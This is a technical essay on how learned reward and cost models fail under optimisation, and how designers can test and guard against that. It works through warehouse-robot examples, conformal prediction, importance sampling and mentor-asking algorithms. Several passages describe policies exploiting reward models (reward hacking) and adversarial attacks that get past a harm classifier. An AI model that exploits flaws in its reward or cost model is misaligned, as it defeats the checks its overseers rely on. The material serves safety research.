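Suppose the chance that a response scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gains as much at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the high scores are errors, the true quality of 99,999 responses in 100,000 is unchanged, and the remaining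 response could be of any quality.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward but have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model, because the original model almost never produces that sequence.

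Gao and colleagues did see true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were probably not independent of quality, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make a response worse. The same seems likely for a cost model. For example, a detector that misses crouching workers misses the people who are hardest to avoid.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. At order 2, the Rényi divergence is $\log C_\pi$ with the original policy as $\pi_0$, so it is closely related to the limit that Wachi and colleagues use. In the example above, it rises from 11.5 for the first policy to 18.4 for the second as the policy concentrates on rarer responses, whereas the KL divergence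 falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the learned reward when tails shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, for any positive $\theta$. The tail in the example is too heavy for their theorem, but limiting the order-2 divergence still limits the gain because the score has a finite variance.

They tested this on a small language model, after raising reward scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power to create heavy tails. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model that wasn't used in training. Its score rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. Part of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty, because both penalties had the same weight and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence.

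A second experiment trained policies to attack a reward model, a method that earlier work had shown can find nonsensical text with very high scores. With the KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept rising while the score from a separate reward model eventually fell. With Rényi penalties, both scores levelled off. Because the training was designed to search for weaknesses, this is evidence that reinforcement learning can find them in a reward model from 2025, but not that ordinary training searches for them.

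### What carries over from rewards to costs

An optimiser that chooses among many options tends to pick those with overestimated rewards and underestimated costs, and the more options it can reach, the larger these errors can be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which virtually any objective that scores outcomes, including one with a learned cost on states, leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. It also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe while still producing valuable outcomes.

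Training pushes the reward up throughout, but it stops pushing the modelled cost down once the policy is within budget. This gives only limited protection, because the reward still steers the policy among all the behaviours that the cost model allows. In the experiments by Wachi and colleagues, the safety filter only accepted or rejected responses, and the reward model alone determined which accepted responses were amplified.

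Costs that can't be negative also limit the incentive to exploit an error. A huge overestimate of reward makes a policy very attractive, as in the heavy-tailed example, but an underestimate of cost can only lower a harmful action's cost to zero. This doesn't limit the harm itself, and a policy might start a fire to save two minutes on a delivery if the cost model doesn't cover fires. Cost models in the style of Safe RLHF don't even limit the incentive in this way, because their costs can be negative.

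The largest difference is that training can greatly increase the rate of catastrophic responses while hardly affecting average quality, which is what Gao and colleagues measured. Suppose a language model gives a catastrophic response once in 10,000 times, and training raises the rate to one in 100 while leaving everything else alone. The KL divergence is only 0.036, less than a fifth of the 0.19 that results from picking the better of two responses. A limit on $C_\pi$ is not much stricter here, since $C_\pi = 2$ also permits a rate of one in 100. Limiting the largest ratio of new to old probability works better, because if no response may become more than twice as likely, the rate can't exceed two in 10,000.

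## How can a wrong cost function be detected before it is relied on?

Researchers who use a benchmark can train a policy on a learned cost and then look up the true cost of its behaviour. Li, Ruan and Geng did this and found policies that met their learned budget but exceeded the true one. A company that runs a real warehouse has no true cost to look up, so it has to estimate one from incident reports, reviewed footage, staged accidents and simulation, all of which are incomplete.

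### What to measure

Overall accuracy is not very informative when catastrophes are rare. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) instead control the miss rate, the share of unsafe situations that get no alarm.

The modelled cost also has to be accurate near the budget, where a small error decides whether a policy passes. The warehouse robot's budget of 0.1 allows a strike in one shift in 1,000. Reviewers who watch 3,000 shifts and find no strike can be 95 per cent confident that the policy is within budget. But a policy that strikes people half as often as the budget allows has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 shifts without a strike. This check would fail most such policies unless the reviewers watched many more shifts.

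A cost model can do well on both counts and still fail once a policy optimises against it. Wang and colleagues stress that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a system will behave safely. The most direct test is to train a policy on the cost model, in simulation if possible, and have independent judges or instruments measure the harm the policy does. Tetteh and Fleming instead tested their vision-language scores on recordings of policies that had never trained on those scores. Such a test shows whether a score contains information about danger, but not how a policy trained on the score would exploit it.

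### How many catastrophes the model has to catch

Suppose the cost model misses a fraction $m$ of catastrophes. If the designers test it on $n$ independent catastrophes that it has not seen in training, it catches all of them with probability $(1-m)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $m$ is the value at which such a perfect result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

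The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly $-3$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody suffered a particular side effect.

The table shows what a perfect test result would establish. The last column shows how long the fleet of 100 warehouse robots would take to produce that many strikes.

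| Catastrophes, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 per cent | 50 days |
| 120 | 2.5 per cent | 200 days |
| 299 | 1 per cent | 16 months |
| About 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 137 years |

Nobody would collect strikes this way, so most of the examples have to come from simulation or staged accidents, and the limit then applies to simulated or staged strikes.

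A single miss among the 299 raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version of the formula for other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, a limit of 1 per cent requires 459 catastrophes with no misses, instead of 299.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If 12 of the 299 strikes involve crouching workers, the model could miss up to 22 per cent of strikes on crouching workers. The examples must also be independent, so 300 frames of one collision count as one example.

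*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns readers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before they trust a count of zero. Held-out catastrophes need a similar check. If the designers take them from the robot's own collision log, they get only the collisions that the robot detected, and a perfect score on those doesn't show whether the cost function would label the undetected ones as catastrophic.

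### Guarantees from a few examples

Thirty known catastrophes are too few to show that a fixed alarm misses fewer than 5 per cent, but Luo and colleagues show that designers can get a weaker guarantee by using the same 30 to set the alarm's threshold, a method called conformal prediction. Suppose the alarm sounds when a state's danger score is at or above the lowest score among $N$ known catastrophes. If a new catastrophe comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $N+1$, so the alarm misses it with probability at most $1/(N+1)$, or 3.2 per cent with 30 examples.

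This figure is an average over all the sets of 30 examples the designers might have collected, and an unlucky set can do worse. Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet.

A strict guarantee from few examples also causes many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that an alarm based only on such a ranking, with a miss rate of $\varepsilon$ guaranteed from $N$ examples, must go off in at least a fraction $1-(N+1)\varepsilon$ of safe situations. For a miss rate of 1 per cent and 30 examples, that is 69 per cent. With higher target miss rates and about 50 unsafe examples, their driver warning system often had a false alarm rate below 1 per cent.

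### Why the test has to be repeated

All these figures assume that future catastrophes resemble the ones in the test, and training on the cost model breaks that assumption. For example, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated quadcopter that crashed on 52 per cent of its flights because its controller did not know where the obstacles were. From 25 crashes, the team learned a region of suspected unsafe states that contains, on average, at least 90 per cent of that controller's future crash states.

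When Feldman and colleagues made the controller avoid the region, 32 per cent of flights crashed, mostly near the corners of obstacles. If only the remaining 10 per cent of crashes had still happened, the figure would have been about 5 per cent. A controller that stays out of the region can crash only in places the region doesn't cover, so the miss rate among its crashes is always 100 per cent. Another method switched to a recovery controller when a learned predictor estimated that the risk was high. Half of its flights crashed, even though the predicted risk stayed low.

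Constrained reinforcement learning has the same effect. It removes the catastrophes that the cost model recognises and leaves those it misses, so a miss rate measured before training no longer holds afterwards. The designers need to measure it again on catastrophes from each new policy, and these become harder to find as the policy gets safer, as they do for labelling.

Variety in the examples helps. In another test, Feldman and colleagues changed how often the quadcopter started on each side of the room, and therefore which obstacles it hit. When a quarter of the recorded crashes came from flights that started on one side, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5 per cent however often later flights started there, but when none did, the miss rate rose steeply as those flights became more common.

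### Searching for failures

Testers can also actively search for catastrophes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that search a simulator for disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements, that make a system fail. These methods can look for any failure, look for the most likely failure, or estimate how often failures occur. Looking for the most likely failure is often more useful, because a search for any failure may find only absurd cases, such as five workers stepping in front of the robot at once.

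These searches need a definition of failure and usually a score that guides them towards it, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person. The modelled cost can't play both roles, because a search for high $\hat C$ finds only harm that the model already recognises. To find its misses, testers need an independent measure of harm, $C_{\text{ind}}$, and a search for situations $x$ in which

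$$C_{\text{ind}}(x) > \eta \quad \text{while} \quad \hat C(x) \le \eta.$$

In a warehouse simulator, $C_{\text{ind}}$ could be the exact contact force on each simulated person, while $\hat C$ is computed from the robot's camera images. Such a search would probably find the crouching worker quickly if the simulator includes people who crouch.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed that searching for failures can take far fewer episodes than random testing. They tested a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training for fewer than 300,000. Learning what causes failures from random tests alone would have taken far more episodes than that.

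The researchers trained a failure predictor on records from earlier stages of training, when the same agents failed more often. To find failures, they drew thousands of starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| Task | Random episodes per failure | Episodes per failure with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
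| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians over five agents. For the humanoid, the search cut the time to find a failure from about three days to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. That assumption is doubtful for a policy that has learned to exploit a cost model. The Road Runner system that learned to die in a corner of the screen had found a new kind of failure, and a predictor trained on its earlier records would not have anticipated it.

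### From found failures to a failure rate

A search that picks the most dangerous situations finds failures much more often than they occur in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test result a weight equal to the probability of its situation in normal use divided by the probability of that situation in the test.

Suppose a worker crouches in the robot's path in 1 per cent of shifts, the robot strikes somebody in a tenth of those shifts, and no other strikes occur. In 1,000 random shifts, testers would expect one strike. If they put a crouching worker in half of the simulated shifts instead, they would expect 50. Each of those strikes has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimated strike rate is

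$$\frac{50 \times 0.02}{1{,}000} = 0.001,$$

which is correct. The typical error is about 14 per cent of the estimate, while with random shifts it is as large as the estimate itself.

Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose test situations in this way. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes to be 95 per cent sure that their estimate was within a factor of three of the true failure rate, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In the random tests, 36 of them never failed, so there was no basis for choosing among those. Using importance sampling, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable.

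The estimate can be badly wrong if the testers rarely simulate some of the situations in which the robot fails. Suppose the robot also strikes people on ladders, but the testers almost never simulate ladders because they expect crouching workers to be the problem. Most test runs then contain no ladder strike, and the estimate is too low. In the rare run that does contain one, the strike's huge weight makes the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even while the test is finding more failures.

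A common precaution is to draw some of the test situations from normal use. If a tenth of them are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such a mixture to test language models, whose failures cluster in certain kinds of input, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one to bound the failure probability of a control system. Even with the weights limited, testers still need enough ordinary situations to encounter a hazard they didn't expect.

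Testers now use importance sampling on both robots and language models. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies it to a robot policy that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000, so observing 100 failures would take around 280,000 ordinary trials. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples gave estimates of harmful output close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. These methods estimate how often a system fails under a given definition of failure. If that definition comes from a cost model that is wrong, importance sampling only estimates the wrong quantity more precisely.

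### Driving the miss rate down

Where no instrument can measure the harm, people have to search for the cost function's errors. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to make a classifier's misses extremely rare. A language model added one sentence to a short story excerpt, and the classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury. After initial training, people attacked the classifier in three rounds by looking for injuries it would miss, and each round's successful attacks became new training data. They wrote the first attacks by hand, then used a language model to paraphrase them, and in the last round used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

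Ziegler and colleagues set a very cautious threshold, rejecting any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2 per cent. The classifier therefore rejected about a quarter of harmless examples, but readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A test set of 100,033 ordinary examples contained 2,447 injuries, and the final classifier missed two of them, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 0.26 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 2 in 100,000 filtered sentences would still contain an injury.

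However, the classifier that had not trained on any attacks also missed only two. The low miss rate on ordinary text therefore came from the initial training and the cautious threshold, and training on attacks had no measurable effect. There were too few misses to tell which classifier was best, even with 100,000 labelled examples.

Training on attacks raised the average time to find a new one from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But most of these attacks were borderline cases, and after about an hour one of the researchers got the filter to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes. The team later judged that the project had fallen well short of its aim, and suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. The time people need to find a failure is a useful measure, but it depends heavily on who is looking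 and for what.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to automate the attacks by training a language model to write text on which two classifiers disagreed. The disagreements were often false alarms by one classifier rather than misses by the other, and the texts were too similar. Designers can still use disagreement between models to decide what people should check, but they can't use it to find an injury that both models miss.

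At miss rates this low, errors in the labels matter as much as errors in the classifier. Two labellers checked every test example and disagreed on 391 of the ordinary ones, far more than the two or three that each classifier missed. Together, the four classifiers missed four different examples, and the researchers considered only one of those clearly injurious. Labellers disagreed on about 10 per cent of the attacks, which were more borderline.

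Designers can check whether two labellers define harm the same way. Feldman and colleagues suggest learning a separate unsafe region from each person's labels and testing how well it covers the states the other flagged. Poor coverage suggests that the two disagree about what is unsafe, and pooling their labels would hide that disagreement.

### Hazards that nobody recognises

These tests all need a person or an instrument that recognises the harm. Suppose the reviewers don't know that one of the warehouse doors is a fire exit, and the cost model doesn't account for it either. The robot parks a pallet in front of it every night, and the reviewers mark every shift as safe. The blocked exit is therefore missing from the held-out catastrophes and can't count as a miss. A search has no signal to lead it to the blocked exit, and importance sampling can't help by reweighting an event whose recorded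 harm is zero. Millions of reviewed shifts would not reveal the problem unless a fire broke out, although a fire inspector might notice it on the first visit.

A second source of evidence can reveal some of what the first one misses. Suppose video reviewers find 40 strikes in a year and workers report 50, with 20 on both lists. The reviewers found 20 of the 50 reported strikes, or 40 per cent. If they are equally good at finding the unreported ones, there were about $40/0.4 = 100$ strikes. The two lists contain 70 different strikes, so about 30 are on neither.

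This estimate is too low if the two sources tend to miss the same strikes, for example because light bumps are hard to see on video and workers don't report them. It also leaves out any kind of harm that neither source would record. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that when a model evaluates another system, the quality of the result depends on how independent the evaluator is of that system, and that models that share training data can fail together. Agreement between a second model and the cost model is therefore weak evidence that the cost model is right if both learned from the same footage and the same labellers.

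## What protects a system when its cost function is uncertain?

Testing misses some errors in a cost function, so designers also want methods that limit the harm those errors cause. Most of these methods make the system more cautious where the cost is uncertain. They can help only with errors that show up as uncertainty, and the extra caution usually reduces reward.

### Hazards that the designers never considered

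A written cost function is reliable mainly in the situations its designers had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Instead of obeying a written objective literally, the system treats it as evidence about what the designers wanted. The paper deals with rewards, but a cost works the same way if we count it as a negative reward. The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that worked well where they tried them:

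$$P(\text{written objective} \mid \text{true objective}) \;\propto\; e^{\beta V},$$

where $V$ is the true value of the behaviour that the written objective produces in those situations, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designers choose well.

Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot tested their cost function in a simulator that had shelves but no solvent drums, and wrote no term for scuffing shelves. The simulated robot earns 110 and scuffs two shelves without the term, and earns 108 and scuffs none with it. If scuffs are harmless, omitting the term is the better choice, and designers with $\beta = 1$ omit it 88 per cent of the time. If each scuff does damage worth 5 units of reward, omitting the term yields only 100 while including it still yields 108, so they omit it only 0.03 per cent of the time. If these two possibilities start out equally likely, the omission raises the probability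 that scuffs are harmless to more than 99.9 per cent.

Because the simulator had no drums, a term for drums would have changed nothing there. The designers were equally likely to omit it whether or not drums are dangerous, so the system still treats both possibilities as equally likely. It then plans for the worst objective that is still plausible, so the robot keeps away from drums. In the paper's toy experiment, the designer had considered grass, dirt paths and a target, but not lava. The cautious planner went around the lava, while a planner that took the designer's objective literally crossed it.

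The method gives the wrong answer if a hazard was present in the simulator and the designers overlooked it. For example, if the simulated robot parked pallets in front of a fire exit and the cost function had no term for this, the method would infer that blocking the exit is acceptable. The robot's sensors must also distinguish drums from ordinary boxes, or the method won't be uncertain about the drums. The method also makes the robot avoid harmless things that are new to it, such as a new floor mat.

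### Planning for the bad end of a distribution

A learned constraint can include a measure of its own uncertainty. In the constraint-inference benchmark by Liu and colleagues, one method learns a distribution over constraints. Its neural network produces two outputs for each state and action, which define a Beta distribution over how permissible the action is, from 0 to 1. The cost is 1 minus the permissibility. Training balances fit to the demonstrations against distance from a prior distribution.

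Two places can have the same average cost but very different uncertainty. If the first place has parameters 90 and 10, its average cost is 0.1, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the cost is above 0.15. If the second has parameters 9 and 1, its average cost is also 0.1, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the cost is above 0.28. Liu and colleagues define the cost as a draw from the distribution, which on average treats both places alike. A more cautious designer could use the 5 per cent thresholds, 0.15 and 0.28, instead, and the robot would then avoid the second place more strongly.

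Assuming a pessimistic cost at every step can be far too cautious. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has an average cost of 0.001 and a 5 per cent chance of costing more than 0.003. Adding up the averages gives 1, and adding up the pessimistic values gives 3. If the errors at different steps are independent, they largely cancel, and the total has only about a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 1.05. If a single mistake affects every step in the same way, the total has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 3. Designers therefore need to know how the errors are related, and separate distributions for each state don't contain that information.

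The spread also has to be large where the model has no data. Liu and colleagues' training objective compares the network's output with the prior only at states and actions in the data. Neither the drivers nor the trained policies visit the open pit behind the charging dock, so the spread there is extrapolated by the network and could be small.

### Several cost models and a shared blind spot

Designers can also train several cost models and use the highest of their estimates. In a related approach, *BCPPO* penalizes disagreement between cost predictors, although they all learn from the same cost function.

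Suppose a worker is half hidden behind a rack. Three models, trained on different samples of labelled footage, estimate the cost of driving past at speed as 2, 5 and 80. Driving past at speed saves time worth 40 units of reward, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1. The system would drive past if it used the average estimate of 29, but not if it used the maximum of 80. Using the maximum therefore protects the worker even though only one of the three models gave a high estimate.

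Now suppose the worker is crouching, and none of the footage shows anyone crouching. All three models predict a cost of zero, so the average, the maximum and the disagreement are all zero. Another hundred models trained on the same footage would probably predict zero too.

The effect of combining models on error rates depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each of three models misses 10 per cent of strikes and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe steps, and any one of them can raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same strike 0.1 per cent of the time, and the false alarm rate rises to about 3 per cent. If 8 per cent of strikes involve crouching workers whom no model recognises, the combined miss rate is just over 8 per cent, and the false alarm rate still rises to about 3 per cent. Training makes the overlap worse, because the policy gains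 reward by moving to states where all the cost estimates are low. Limiting how narrowly the policy can concentrate its choices can slow this down.

A more direct approach is to search for a model that disagrees. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, adjust a reward model $r$ to minimise

$$\big[J_r(\pi_r) - J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \beta L(r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ draws several responses and returns the one that $r$ scores highest, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, and $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts people's comparisons. The adjusted model still fits the comparisons but scores the behaviour that exploits it as low as possible. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen with the adjusted model beat human-written ones 39.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.0 per cent with the ordinary model.

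For a cost, the same search would raise the modelled cost of the policy's behaviour as far as the labels allow. If the labels include no crouching workers, the search could assign a high cost to striking one, and so reveal a danger that separately trained models all miss. It could also assign a high cost to a harmless corner that nobody has labelled. Xu and colleagues tested the search only on rewards, and their guarantee compares the result only with policies that the data cover. They also warn that too much pessimism excludes good policies.

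### What a confidence bound covers

Even with a perfect cost function, designers can only estimate a policy's average cost from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this source of error for language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, extends Safe RLHF, and it splits the prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate on one set under a deliberately strict constraint,

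$$\text{mean}(\hat C) + K \times \text{standard deviation}(\hat C) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the budget and $K$ grows with the required confidence. It then tests the candidate on the other set. If $m$ responses have an average cost of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the upper limit on the true average of $\hat C$ is

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The method returns the candidate only if this limit is within the budget. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designers can keep their original model. The theorem states that the method returns a policy over the budget with probability at most $\delta$, a number that the designers choose.

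The budget in that theorem applies to $\hat C$, so the test accounts for sampling error but not for harm that the cost model misses. On the warehouse route through the restocking area, where the detector fails to recognise anyone, every shift has a modelled cost of zero. The upper limit is therefore zero however many shifts are recorded, and the policy always passes even though its true cost is 1.

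Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that Safe RLHF used to fix the level of the cost. Whether a policy passes can therefore depend on an arbitrary zero point.

The guarantee can also fail when harm is rare, because the theorem assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. The robot that strikes somebody in one shift in 500 has a true mean cost of 0.2, above the budget of 0.1, but it has a 37 per cent chance of striking nobody in a test of 500 shifts. The sample average and standard deviation would then both be zero, and the robot would pass. Its chance of passing is therefore at least 37 per cent, even if $\delta$ is set at 10 per cent. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs only a known range of costs. With costs from 0 to 100 and $\delta = 0.1$, this method would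 need about 1.15 million shifts without a strike to establish a mean below 0.1. If every strike costs exactly 100, counting strikes instead would need only about 2,300 such shifts.

In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the cost budget. This puts the failure rate below about 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, just under the 10 per cent that $\delta$ allows, but the cost model that HC-RLHF relies on also determined what counted as a failure. GPT-4's judgments on 100 test prompts provide some independent evidence. It found HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. It also preferred them for helpfulness by 55 to 30, so the stricter constraint did not visibly reduce helpfulness there.

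Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, similarly take the reward and cost models as fixed and prove how accurately the multiplier $\lambda$ can be estimated from a small set of prompts. When they selected responses with different multipliers, harmfulness scores from a Safe RLHF cost model changed clearly, while GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings hardly moved. They attribute the discrepancy to GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73. That is plausible, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings would also hardly move if the multiplier mainly changed features that only the cost models score as harmful.

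Methods that are robust to wrong dynamics, such as the worst-case training of Mankowitz and colleagues, have the same limitation. If a wet floor could raise the fast route's strike rate from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, a worst-case estimate raises the route's modelled cost from 0.2 to 0.3, and the robot becomes more careful. On the restocking route, $\hat C$ is zero whether the floor is wet or dry, so the worst-case estimate is also zero. The robot therefore gives up reward to guard against slippery floors without becoming any safer around crouching workers.

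### When no constraint in the assumed class fits

Every method for learning a cost searches within some class of functions, and the true cost may lie outside it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, propose a method that can sometimes detect this. The robot plans a few seconds ahead, subject to a constraint of the form

$$\phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi) \le 0,$$

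where $\xi$ is the planned motion, the $\phi_i$ are features chosen by the designers, and the weights $\theta_i$ are unknown. The designers give a range for each weight. A person watches and corrects the robot by direction only, such as "left", without saying how far.

Each correction rules out the weights under which it would have made no sense. The robot then continues with weights near the centre of the remaining set, so that, with $r$ features, any correction removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the set. With two features, ten corrections shrink the set at least a thousandfold. With 20 features, the same reduction could take up to 135 corrections.

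The method needs at most a certain number of corrections, which depends on the range of weights it searches and the required precision. If the person's constraint lies within the range, the method finds it before reaching that maximum. If the constraint lies outside, the set of remaining weights shrinks towards the edge of the range, and the method reports failure when the weights are very close to the edge. In a simulated pendulum task, the method needed about 12 corrections on average when the range was wide enough, and it reported failure after seven when the range excluded the true weights.

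The test detects only some wrong classes. The theorem assumes that some weights on the chosen features can express the person's constraint, even if those weights are out of range. If the safe speed depends on the robot's load and no feature measures load, no weights can express the constraint, and the set of candidate weights could shrink around a point in the middle of the range without triggering a report. The only sign of trouble would then be that the person still has to correct the robot after the maximum number of corrections.

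The proof also requires that corrections point, on average, towards a better balance of safety and task performance, and that people make them before the robot leaves the safe region. But the algorithm acts on each correction separately, so one push in the wrong direction can permanently eliminate the right weights. People also won't correct a robot for blocking a fire exit if they see nothing wrong with that.

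### Asking a person in unfamiliar situations

When a system is unsure, it can ask a mentor what to do instead of relying on a cost function. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, studies when this keeps a system safe. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake at step $t$, given none so far. The goal is to maximise the product of all the $\mu_t$, because a high average is not enough. For example, a robot that is 99.99 per cent safe at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without such a mistake.

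The system never observes $\mu_t$ and learns only from the mentor's actions. It therefore needs some link between one situation and another. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, the assumption is

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Advice given for a similar situation $x'$ is then almost as safe as new advice. For example, if $L$ is 0.0001 per kilogram, reusing advice for a 50-kilogram load on a 60-kilogram load changes the chance of safety by at most 0.1 percentage points.

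Even with this assumption, a system cannot in general ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell construct a world with many small groups of situations, in which the mentor's advice for one group gives no information about the others. A system that rarely asks has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but there are so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain, although the mentor would never cause one.

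The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The algorithm records its past questions and the mentor's answers. When a learner proposes an action, the algorithm finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation differs too much from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor what to do. It also occasionally asks at random to improve the learner. As the number of steps $T$ grows, both the gap in safety between the system and the mentor and the share of steps on which the system asks go to zero.

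A robot that has only asked about light loads has a reason to ask when it meets a heavy one, as long as its comparison of situations includes load. SABRE, by contrast, asked nothing when all its candidate rules ignored load. Because the algorithm never uses $\mu_t$, the guarantee holds for every kind of harm that satisfies the assumption and that the mentor avoids, including harm that nobody listed.

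*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the result from safety to reward. It proved that an agent can earn almost as much reward per step as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, in a world with infinitely many states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. The agent starts out not knowing which actions are dangerous, so without help it could not tell an untried action that leads to lasting high reward from one that causes a catastrophe.

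The later paper also improves the bound on the number of questions, but the bound is still weak when situations have many dimensions. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, compared with $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ in the earlier paper. For $n = 10$, halving it takes about four million times as many steps, instead of four trillion. A real robot might need far fewer questions, but these upper bounds don't guarantee that a warehouse robot would soon stop interrupting staff with them.

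*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) addresses cases where no mentor is available by giving the algorithm an option to do nothing. The algorithm tries an action only when the situation is familiar enough to rule out a catastrophic error. It cannot succeed if every situation is far from the familiar ones, because it then has no safe way to learn which actions are worthwhile. Doing nothing must also be safe, but a robot standing in front of a fire exit can endanger people by staying still.

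Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent defer to a mentor by changing its beliefs about rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible. After long experience of high rewards, it expects that a novel plan could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it greatly. It hands control to the mentor whenever its predicted average reward falls to $-1$ or below. If the only possible outcomes are a steady reward of 1 and a disaster with a steady reward of $-L$, the agent hands over control when the probability of disaster reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 18 per cent for $L = 10$ and 0.2 per cent for $L = 1{,}000$.

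The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, and in the long run does about as well as its best mentor. Under the safety theorem, no event with a sufficiently simple description happens for the first time while the agent is acting on its own plan. "The robot blocks a door" might be such an event. Once a mentor has blocked a door, perhaps harmlessly for a minute, the theorem no longer rules out the agent blocking one at night. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the overseer in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments had to recognise every catastrophic one.

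A larger $L$ makes the agent more cautious, but the bound on its typical shortfall in reward grows almost in proportion to $L$. The proofs also concern an idealised agent that weighs up all computable environments, which real systems can only approximate.

### Matching the protection to the error

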